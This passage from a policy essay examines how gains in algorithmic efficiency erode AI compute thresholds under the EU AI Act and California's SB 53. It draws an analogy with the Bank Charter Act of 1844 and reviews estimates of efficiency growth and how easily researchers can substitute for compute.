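| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

A small k raises the estimate in two ways. If compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress, so b rises faster. Matching each unit of b also takes a larger increase in compute. Ho and his co-authors could not explain why k was so low for LLaMA 3.1 and trusted that result less, but had no strong reason to leave it out. The estimate for the whole industry therefore depends largely on twelve models from one company.

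They also calculated g from the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not these were the most capable, and got about 9 a year, with a range from 3 to 40. This figure may be more useful for judging a compute threshold, since the models most likely to escape one are those that get the most from little compute.

The name "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading for what b measures, because b includes anything that raises a score without raising training compute, such as better training text or letting a model work for longer on each question. b is therefore a rough measure of several things the legal counts omit, but it is a poor guide to how much each one contributes.

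### Other estimates of the rate

Before this work, the usual estimate was that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year. It came from Epoch AI, which estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a set level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also cites a later estimate of threefold and a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

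The second figure of 3 comes from *The Price of Progress*, in which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running models. They measured how fast the price of a given benchmark performance had fallen, using only open models so that competition between sellers would not distort the prices, and divided out the falling cost of hardware. A model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train, so this result supports the figure for training only indirectly.

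*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites published estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, the highest from MIRI. Experiments reported in 2026 also produced different results, partly because they tested different things.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models using recipes and text from different years in combination, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

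This figure is low, but it covers only public pretraining methods, tested in training runs ten million times smaller than the American threshold. Patel and Han think better network designs helped mainly by making much larger runs possible, because they kept training stable and fit it into the available memory. A test at 10^19 FLOP cannot measure that benefit. Patel and Han also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too.

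A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun points to a faster rate. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight chips. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the contest in April 2026, according to its *Notes*. A summary by 4o4-ai says training time fell 31-fold between May 2024 and March 2026, or about 6.5-fold a year. Some of that may come from software that keeps the chips busier, which would save time without reducing the number of operations counted as compute. The model has only 124 million parameters, so this result may not carry over to the largest runs either.

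Estimates of g differ widely, but the time a threshold lasts varies less because it depends on the logarithm of g. Doubling g from 3 to 6 shortens the time for a tenfold fall from 2.1 years to 1.3. Even at Patel and Han's estimate of 1.9 a year, a tenfold fall would take 3.6 years.

### Why OpenAI's loss figures do not give g

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as a basis for limits that AI companies could share. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had measured 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, according to Radar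 Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that by November 2026 it was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, and 0.732 for an unreleased one. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 40 per cent, and 0.761 means about 47 per cent.

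Loss depends on effective compute, A × C, so it also falls when a developer uses more compute. A fall in loss therefore does not by itself show that algorithms began improving seven times as fast. Working out g from loss requires each model's training compute, which companies usually keep secret.

gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that ordinary events could explain most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then succeeded. Greg Brockman, the company's president, also described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If researchers improved efficiency threefold every year, but their company first used the improvements in a large run at the end of the second year, its released models would show no gain for two years and then a ninefold jump, even though g was 3 throughout.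 gw offers this as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain of it.

A sevenfold acceleration in loss could instead understate the acceleration in effective compute, because equal reductions in loss require larger and larger increases in effective compute. Some text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor. If that floor is 0.60 on some test, and halving the distance to it takes a thousand times more effective compute, a model that starts at 0.92 reaches 0.76 after the first thousandfold increase and only 0.68 after the second.

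The measurements also have weaknesses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out. Even if the figures are exact, training on better code could lower a model's loss on code by more than it improves the model at other tasks.

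Because loss does not reflect post-training, it can also miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had a loss of 0.902. The three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Anyone estimating g from loss alone would have found almost no progress between them. By thezvi's reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering.

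In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss fell much faster than before, but the capability indices did not speed up as much. On 5 December METR suggested a possible reason, that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text as they work. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. If so, two models with the same loss could score very differently on tasks that reward long reasoning.

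The loss figures are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved rapidly in 2026. They don't show how much of that improvement another developer could get without extra compute, and a fixed threshold weakens only by that amount.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic supplied more direct evidence on 4 December 2026. Kaplan described a number of Claude models as trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them with considerably less, and some of these models had advanced the frontier of capability. According to 机器之心, he also thought it possible for a developer to stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

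Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, gave the same information on the same day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he said a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss capable models. That threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had supported the figure in California's SB 53 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it had been recommending 10^25 for large developers.

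According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026), the disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. That makes it comparable with the American thresholds. A company that kept every run below 10^26 FLOP would have no duties under the California or New York law, however capable its models were. If Kaplan is right about the future, a leading developer could be exempt from both laws in this way.

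The disclosure also shows that a threshold based on raw compute alone can cover one model but not another with the same effective compute, because a more efficient company uses less raw compute to train its model. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than most of its competitors, although he cannot see their figures.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency (A) | Effective compute | Above 10^26 FLOP? |
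|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient company | 5 × 10^25 | 6 | 3 × 10^26 | No |
| Less efficient company | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2 | 3 × 10^26 | Yes |

Only the less efficient company has to report on its model, although the two models should be about equally capable.

Kaplan's statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, not all of them, and gives no figure for any particular model. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. These include the strongest models the company has released. The statement also leaves out unreleased models. By November Anthropic was using one internally that scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. That model may well have exceeded the threshold.

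So the American threshold may still apply to the most capable models while missing others close behind them. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably applies to more of them, since McCandlish expected a threshold at that level to bring more Claude models under regulation. How long that lasts depends on g. If a model released at the end of 2026 took just under 10^26 FLOP, a developer could match it with 10^25 by the spring of 2028 at g = 6, or by early 2029 at g = 3.

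### More developers and a higher frontier

Better algorithms let more developers reach a given capability, and they let the developers with the most compute go beyond what anyone could do before. To illustrate both effects, suppose there are three developers whose training compute never changes and who all use the best available methods. Suppose also that a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of 10^26.

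| Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute at the start | After 2.1 years at g = 3 | After 4.2 years at g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^28 |
| 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |

At the start, only the largest developer can train a dangerous model. After 4.2 years all three can, and the largest has a hundred times its initial effective compute. At g = 6 the same changes take 2.6 years. The largest developer stays ahead by the same factor, and would pull further ahead if it kept its best methods to itself.

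Whether this weakens a threshold depends on what the threshold is for. If lawmakers want officials to examine every model that can do a certain kind of harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the main problem is that capability spreads to smaller developers. In the example, the developer with 10^25 FLOP reaches the dangerous level after 2.1 years while staying well below a threshold of 10^26, so the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend would miss its model.

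The threshold still gives some warning. The largest developer reached the dangerous level 2.1 years before the next developer, and had to report its model. Officials who studied that model would know what smaller developers could soon produce, and could use the time to prepare hospitals or tighten controls on dangerous materials. At g = 6 they would have 1.3 years. They would have less time if they did not learn of the danger as soon as the first model appeared.

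A threshold can also keep officials informed about the most capable models, where new dangers are likely to appear first. The spread of capability to smaller developers does little harm to this purpose, since they are not at the frontier. A rising frontier does weaken it, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. At g = 6, a run of 10^26 FLOP has 216 times as much effective compute after three years as at the start. If the law still requires only a short report above 10^26 FLOP, a far more powerful model faces the same light duty. And if leading developers can stay at the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, as Kaplan expects, officials may not hear about their models at all.

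Algorithmic efficiency is less of a threat to the aim of sparing universities and small firms. Better algorithms do not change how many operations a small laboratory can afford, so a laboratory below the threshold stays below it until chips become cheaper or its budget grows. But better algorithms also make the exempt models more capable, which makes the exemption riskier.

A fixed threshold can cover more models every year and still miss more of the dangerous ones. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. By then, a model just above the threshold may be well behind the frontier. Officials could be supervising hundreds of models while a developer with unusually efficient methods trains a more dangerous one just below the threshold.

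Barnett considers an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above a set number of operations and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Better algorithms would weaken this agreement in two ways. Developers in the monitored centres could train dangerous models without exceeding the limit, so governments would have to lower it. Others could eventually train such models on groups of chips too small to monitor. Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

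That point is years away at the rates discussed here. One Nvidia A100, running at full speed for a year, performs about 10^22 operations, or one ten-thousandth of 10^26. The compute needed for a given capability would take 8.4 years to fall by a factor of 10,000 at g = 3, and 5.1 years at g = 6. Nobody knows whether progress can continue at these rates for that long, or whether the methods would work in such a small training run.

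Secret projects with thousands of chips are a more immediate concern. backslashN regarded Anthropic's disclosure as very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A proposal called Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that governments could watch every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, a group of chips small enough to hide could sooner be enough to exploit those advances.

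Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then have made training about three times as efficient. On those figures, matching Fable 5.0 would still take 10^26 FLOP, or about 50,000 A100s running for nearly eleven weeks, which would be hard to conceal. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a secret project could match it 2.1 years later with 5,000 A100s.

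## Whether the substitute still depends on the limited input

A limit on one input can still restrain the total if people need some of that input to produce the substitute. Banks needed notes and coin to pay depositors who wanted cash, which restrained deposits strongly in a panic but only weakly in a boom. AI companies need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A limit on the size of a single training run would still let them run as many smaller experiments as they liked. A limit on a company's total compute could slow algorithmic progress, but estimates of the slowdown conflict.

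### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose bakers' wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of machines. If bakeries respond by using 5 per cent more machinery per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20 per cent more, it is 2. A taxi firm that needs exactly one driver for each car has an elasticity of zero, because one driver cannot drive two cars at once, whatever the wage.

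A standard formula shows what this means for a limit:

Y = (aX^ρ + (1 − a)S^ρ)^(1/ρ)

elasticity = 1 / (1 − ρ)

Y is the output, X is the limited input and S is the substitute. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of X. The number ρ, which cannot exceed 1, sets the elasticity. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = X^a × S^(1 − a), with an elasticity of 1.

If ρ is −1, S^ρ equals 1/S, which shrinks towards zero as S grows without limit. With X fixed, only the term with X is left, so Y approaches a^(1/ρ) × X, which is 2X when a is 0.5. Output has an upper bound of this kind whenever the elasticity is below 1, but not when it is 1 or above. The table shows the output when X is 100 and a is 0.5.

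| Substitute (S) | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 182 | 316 | 433 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 1,000 | 3,025 |
| Growing without end | Approaches 200 | No bound | No bound |

A bound can be too high to matter. With the same weights, the bound is about 5X at an elasticity of 0.7 but 512X at 0.9.

The substitutes alone could raise the totals that lawmakers cared about indefinitely while the limited input stayed fixed, because deposits add to notes pound for pound and effective compute, A × C, has an elasticity of 1. Any restraint therefore had to come earlier, when banks created deposits or researchers looked for better algorithms.

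### The dispute over deposits

Torrens and Overstone believed that deposits rested on notes and coin. A bank had to pay its depositors in cash when they asked for it, so a careful banker kept cash equal to some share of his deposits. This share is the reserve ratio:

deposits = reserves / reserve ratio

At a reserve ratio of 20 per cent, £10 million of reserves supports £50 million of deposits. If the banks lose £1 million of reserves, they must reduce deposits by £5 million. On this reasoning, a limit on notes would also limit deposits, so Parliament did not need to count deposits. *International trade* argues more cautiously that banks seeking the largest profit will, in the long run, expand deposits as their reserves increase and reduce them as reserves fall, although the relation sometimes fails.

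The argument holds only if the ratio of reserves to deposits is stable. Reserves of £10 million support £50 million of deposits at a ratio of 20 per cent, but £100 million at 10 per cent. Bankers who lost £1 million of those reserves could also keep deposits at £50 million by letting the ratio fall from 20 to 18 per cent.

Banks also could not be relied on to restrain one another. *The Rationale of Central Banking and the Free Banking Alternative* (Smith, 1936) lists an objection by Norman, a member of the Currency School, that the regular exchange of notes between banks does not restrain them if they all expand their issue at the same pace. The exchange of cheques between banks has the same limitation.

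Tooke and Fullarton denied that notes controlled the rest of credit. Merchants who expected prices to rise could buy without notes, by cheque or on account with their suppliers. Mill quotes Tooke telling a Commons committee in 1832 that prices had moved before the note circulation did in every notable case he had studied. If so, the larger circulation could not have caused the higher prices.

In March 1844, two months before Peel announced his plan, Tooke also predicted in *An Inquiry into the Currency Principle* that people would find it intolerably inconvenient if money really contracted with every export of gold. He thought they would devise some of what Norman called "economising expedients", ways to do business with less cash. But he doubted that money would contract so regularly. Britain held a large stock of gold that was waiting for a buyer or kept for settling debts abroad, some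 of it in the Bank of England's vaults, and merchants could export this gold without taking any coin out of circulation.

Mill accepted most of this for the period when speculation is growing. He thought excessive credit usually grew through loans that banks added to customers' accounts. But he disagreed with Tooke and Fullarton about what happens once prices stop rising. Speculators then borrow to avoid selling at a loss, and before 1844 banks could help them by issuing more notes. Deposits were a poor replacement at this stage because few bankers would take on new liabilities while depositors were withdrawing their money. With notes limited, banks had to cut their loans earlier, interest rates rose earlier, and speculators had to sell earlier. Mill therefore thought the Act had some success in shortening the last stage of a speculation and reducing the loss of gold.

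His account suggests that the elasticity was high while people trusted their banks and fell close to zero in a panic, when depositors insisted on notes or coin. The limit therefore had the least effect during a boom, when Peel most wanted to restrain credit, and the most effect in a panic, when ministers had to suspend it.

### Reserves after 1844

Bankers continued to choose their own reserve ratios after 1844. *Banking Reserves and Currency Reform* (1891) warned that mistakes with deposits were as certain to bring disaster as mistakes with notes, yet deposits had no safeguard comparable to the Act. Arthur Cobb published *Banks' Cash Reserves* the same year, partly to offer an alternative to the one-pound note scheme that the Chancellor, George Goschen, had outlined in Leeds.

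Few early balance sheets survive, so the average ratio is hard to establish for the first decades under the Act. The national totals at least set an upper limit, because banks could not hold more notes and coin than the country had.

| | About 1850 | 1891 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and coin (£ million) | 66 | 133 |
| Deposits (£ million) | 260 | 761 |
| Ratio if banks had held all the notes and coin | 25% | 17% |
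| Cash that banks would need at a 10% ratio (£ million) | 26 | 76 |

The actual ratio must have been well below these upper limits, since the public needed much of the cash for wages and shopping. The totals do not show whether the ratio fell. The stock of notes and coin doubled, so banks could have kept a ratio of 10 per cent in both years.

Most of the additional cash was gold coin, so a banker who wanted larger reserves could keep sovereigns in his vault or exchange gold for notes at the Issue Department. Even if Torrens and Overstone were right that deposits needed a base of cash, the limit on notes could fail to hold deposits down, because that base could grow with the supply of gold.

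Banks also treated their balances at the Bank of England as equal to cash. If the Bank bought a bill from another bank for £1 million and credited the seller's account, the seller's reserves rose by £1 million, enough to support £10 million of new deposits at a 10 per cent ratio. This required no new gold from abroad and no new notes from the Issue Department. The system's need for actual notes was thus concentrated in the banking reserve, and it was not apparent until depositors wanted cash.

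### How much compute it takes to find a better algorithm

A deposit needs some reserve behind it for as long as it exists, so a loss of gold can force banks to reduce deposits they have already created. Researchers need compute to find and test an algorithm, but after that, anyone who knows the method can use it. A limit on compute can therefore slow the discovery of new methods, but it can't take away the efficiency developers have already gained.

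Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute such discoveries have taken. He catalogued 36 pretraining improvements that two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had adopted directly or inherited from their predecessors. For each one, he estimated the total number of operations used to train all the models in the original research paper. He separately recorded hardware speed, because some research needs many chips at once but only for a short time.

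Many of the discoveries took little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or one part in 2.5 million of 10^26 FLOP. They ran on a single machine with eight chips, and one Nvidia A100 at full speed could repeat them in about a day and a half. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations, often because they only reorganised a calculation and the researchers knew without training a model that the answer would be the same.

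Barnett then asked how many of the improvements researchers could still have made under a strict cap. About half would have remained possible if no project could have used more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips would also have left about half possible. He concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

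These figures leave out failed experiments, unpublished early trials, and later work to confirm that a method still helps in larger models. They also exclude everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. The discoveries therefore took more compute than the figures show. However, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully and stopped unpromising experiments sooner, so the discoveries required less compute than was actually used.

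Counting improvements also gives each one equal weight. If the half that could still be developed under a cap were all minor, progress would slow by much more than half. At least one major improvement, the transformer, could have been developed well within both caps.

Discovering improvements is also getting more expensive. Excluding improvements that took a negligible number of operations, the operations used to discover one grew 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If this continues, the median project will need about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and caps at that level could start to restrict discovery.

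### Gains that appear only at large scale

Researchers may need little compute to discover a method but a great deal to benefit from it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with older and newer methods. In one set of experiments, they changed one component of a transformer at a time and measured the extra compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Because the gains overlapped, all the improvements together cut the compute needed 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

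They then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, across a range of model sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold for a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP to 77-fold, by extrapolation, at the compute levels of 2017. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a level they associate with 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to even an early transformer.

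A second improvement of this kind was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text, which gave a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 level. On a logarithmic scale, the two improvements together accounted for 88 per cent of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures depend on extending a trend far beyond the data. The two changes still accounted for more than half of the reconstructed gains when the team varied the steepness of the trend by 25 per cent. However, the 88 per cent is a share only of the gains the team could reconstruct. The team also did not run experiments on training data, and Patel and Han found that in small models training data mattered more than methods.

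If most algorithmic gains do grow with compute, a fixed threshold weakens more slowly for small training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates from this work as 1.5-fold a year for small pretraining runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At those rates, the compute needed for a given capability would take 5.7 years to fall tenfold for a small developer and 2.5 years at the frontier. Better algorithms would therefore put dangerous capabilities within reach of small developers later than the calculations with a single value of A imply.

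A ceiling on compute would also deny developers some of the benefit of methods they already have. Gundlach and colleagues add that it could keep them from finding new ones, because a method that looks useless in a small experiment might be valuable in a large one. They think limits on the growth of compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

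Davidson accepts the principle but expects the effect to be small. He asks whether AI could rapidly improve its own software while the supply of chips stays roughly constant, and he uses invented numbers to show how much the usual measurements could mislead. Suppose a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. Part of that gain exists only because the second run was larger. At 10^25 FLOP, the new methods produce a model that would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 with the old ones, so the gain with compute held constant is 2.5-fold.

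In this example, freezing compute removes about a quarter of the gain. This differs from Gundlach and colleagues' result largely because they measured progress over a longer period, starting from a design that predates 2017. Training runs have grown enormously since then. Davidson thinks AI companies compare their methods every few months, so compute has had little time to grow between comparisons. He asks companies to publish the figures that would settle the question.

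His calculation is the better guide to the first year or so of a freeze. Over a longer period the two positions come closer, because the growth in compute that a freeze prevents keeps accumulating. The calculation also covers only methods researchers have found, so it cannot include those they would overlook without larger experiments.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

A company that could not get more compute might hire more researchers to choose experiments more carefully. It might also use AI systems to do the researchers' work, and the supply of research labour could then grow very fast. The formula applies directly, with experiment compute as X, research labour as S and research effort as Y. If the elasticity were below 1, fixed compute would put an upper limit on research effort, however many researchers or AI systems the company added.

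Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose over the period while the price of compute fell steeply. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor must be easy to substitute for each other. The estimate was 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses six times as much compute per employee.

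Whitfill and Wu then redefined the compute input as the number of experiments a company could afford at close to the size of its largest models, instead of the number of operations. They did so because a researcher may need to test a method at that size, and the largest models kept growing. Although each operation became cheaper, the price of one of these experiments rose faster than wages. On this definition the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

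The estimates disagree about whether small experiments reliably predict how a method will perform in a large model. If they do, raw compute is the right input and companies can use less of it; otherwise, the number of large experiments matters. The history of the transformer partly supports both views. Researchers could see its advantage in small models, but those models greatly understated how valuable it would become.

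Other published figures measure less closely related kinds of substitution. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI that starts from an elasticity of 0.7 between capital and labour in American manufacturing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, for substitution between the tasks that make up AI research. His model includes the compute that runs automated researchers but not the compute that their experiments would use.

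The last column of this table shows the factor by which research effort could increase if labour grew without limit while compute stayed fixed. The figures are for the case where each input initially accounts for half of the cost.

| Source of the estimate | Elasticity | Most that research effort could multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | No bound |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute with a different price calculation | 0.89 | About 300 |
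| Manufacturing figure cited by Epoch AI | 0.7 | About 5 |
| Tadepalli, between research tasks | 0.61 | About 3 |
| Whitfill and Wu, large experiments | About 0 | 1 (no increase) |

Whitfill and Wu say their checks all give similar results. But 0.89 is below 1 and their main estimate is above it, even if a 300-fold bound would restrain little in practice.

Their data are also weak, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They could not observe research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90 per cent of research and development compute went to experiments and 10 per cent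 to final training runs. The two sources may draw the line between research and training in different places. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote that later paper, which calls the evidence on substitution inconclusive.

Even an elasticity of zero would only slow algorithmic progress, not stop it, because a constant research effort keeps producing discoveries. On Tadepalli's central figures, research input has grown about 2.4-fold a year and efficiency about 2.5-fold, so each doubling of all the research done so far has roughly doubled efficiency. If research input stopped growing today and progress were proportional to current effort, efficiency would still rise about fourfold in three years, compared with sixteenfold on the present trend. A tenfold gain would take nearly nine years instead of two and a half. These figures are only a rough guide to training, since Tadepalli measures research input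 by staff numbers and efficiency mainly by the cost of running models.

AI assistance could offset some of the slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate without additional people or compute if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the increase per point has been 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been rising.

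### A limit on one run and a limit on total compute

A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP on each training run would do little to stop this research. A company could run ten thousand experiments of 10^22 FLOP each, using as much compute in total as one run at the ceiling, without any single experiment coming near the limit. Even the median project in Barnett's forecast for 2028 would need only a hundredth of the permitted amount.

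Such a ceiling could even slightly increase the compute used for research. Suppose a company uses 10^27 FLOP a year, divided as in the estimate for OpenAI, with 9 × 10^26 for experiments and 10^26 for a final run. If a ceiling forces it to halve the final run, it can move 5 × 10^25 FLOP to experiments, increasing their compute by about 6 per cent. The ceiling would slow algorithmic progress only where a method must be used in runs above the permitted size to show its value or deliver most of it.

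A limit on the company's total compute would also cover its experiments. The company would have to divide a fixed amount between research, final training runs and serving its customers, and could not avoid the limit by splitting a large project into small ones. This kind of limit could slow algorithmic progress, and would slow it most if researchers need large experiments. It would probably have to be strict, because a company allowed 10^26 FLOP a year could still run about a hundred of Barnett's median projects for 2028 if it used the compute for nothing else.

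Officials would also have to choose between limiting operations and limiting hardware. Barnett's example of a limit on operations is a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month, which chips or cloud companies could enforce. This would not have prevented the development of ZeRO, a method for spreading the training of one model over many chips, because that work used a negligible number of operations but needed hardware with the speed of about 50 H100s. A limit on the number of chips a company may own would have prevented it, but would still let a researcher with a few chips accumulate many operations over several years.

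Neither limit would work well if it applied to only a few companies. A bank that lost its reserves could not back its deposits with a foreign bank's cash, but a developer under a strict limit can read about someone else's method and use it the same day. Barnett draws a similar conclusion about American export controls on chips. He thinks rival countries probably already have enough hardware to keep finding better algorithms.

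## Changing the number or counting more

Lawmakers can keep a rule that limits one input and repair it by changing the number, counting substitutes as well, or restricting the substitutes directly. Lowering a compute threshold can in principle offset better algorithms, but if algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, the threshold has to fall from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP in under four years. The 1970s offer a discouraging precedent for counting more. When the Bank of England limited the growth of bank deposits, lending moved into bills of exchange. Limits on algorithmic research would address the cause of the problem, but they would be much harder to verify than limits on chips.

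### Who can change a threshold

The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, quoted in Heim's *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". It does this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, or within six if either asks for more time. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, so this procedure could roughly keep up if the Commission used it often.

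The provision lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. Heim thinks hardware does not belong on the list, because more efficient chips do not change what 10^25 operations can produce. He adds that the need to adjust even for better algorithms is not obvious.

The wording also leaves open whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability. But the AI Act defines "high impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so as those models improve, the definition could justify raising the threshold.

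California's SB 53 requires officials to review its definitions but doesn't let them make changes. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it still applies to models at the frontier. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could check. The legislature would then have to pass a bill to change the definition. Most California laws take effect on the following 1 January, so a recommendation made now would probably change the threshold in 2028 at the earliest. Efficiency could have grown another sixfold by then.

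### How fast the number would have to fall

A lower limit on banknotes would not have fixed the Act. On Cameron's figures, notes and deposits totalled £109 million in 1844, but deposits alone had reached £761 million by 1891, so even a complete ban on notes could not have returned the total to its 1844 level. An AI regulator, however, can keep effective compute unchanged after a sixfold gain in efficiency by dividing the permitted compute by six.

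If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a threshold that tracks that capability must fall to 10^26 / g^t FLOP after t years.

| Years from now | Threshold at g = 3 (FLOP) | Threshold at g = 6 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

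The threshold falls to 10^23 FLOP after 3.9 years at g = 6, and after 6.3 years at g = 3. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 to decide whether a model is general-purpose, so a rule written for the most powerful models would by then apply to nearly every general-purpose model. At the prices Heim used in 2024, a run of that size would cost about $70,000, an amount many university departments could afford.

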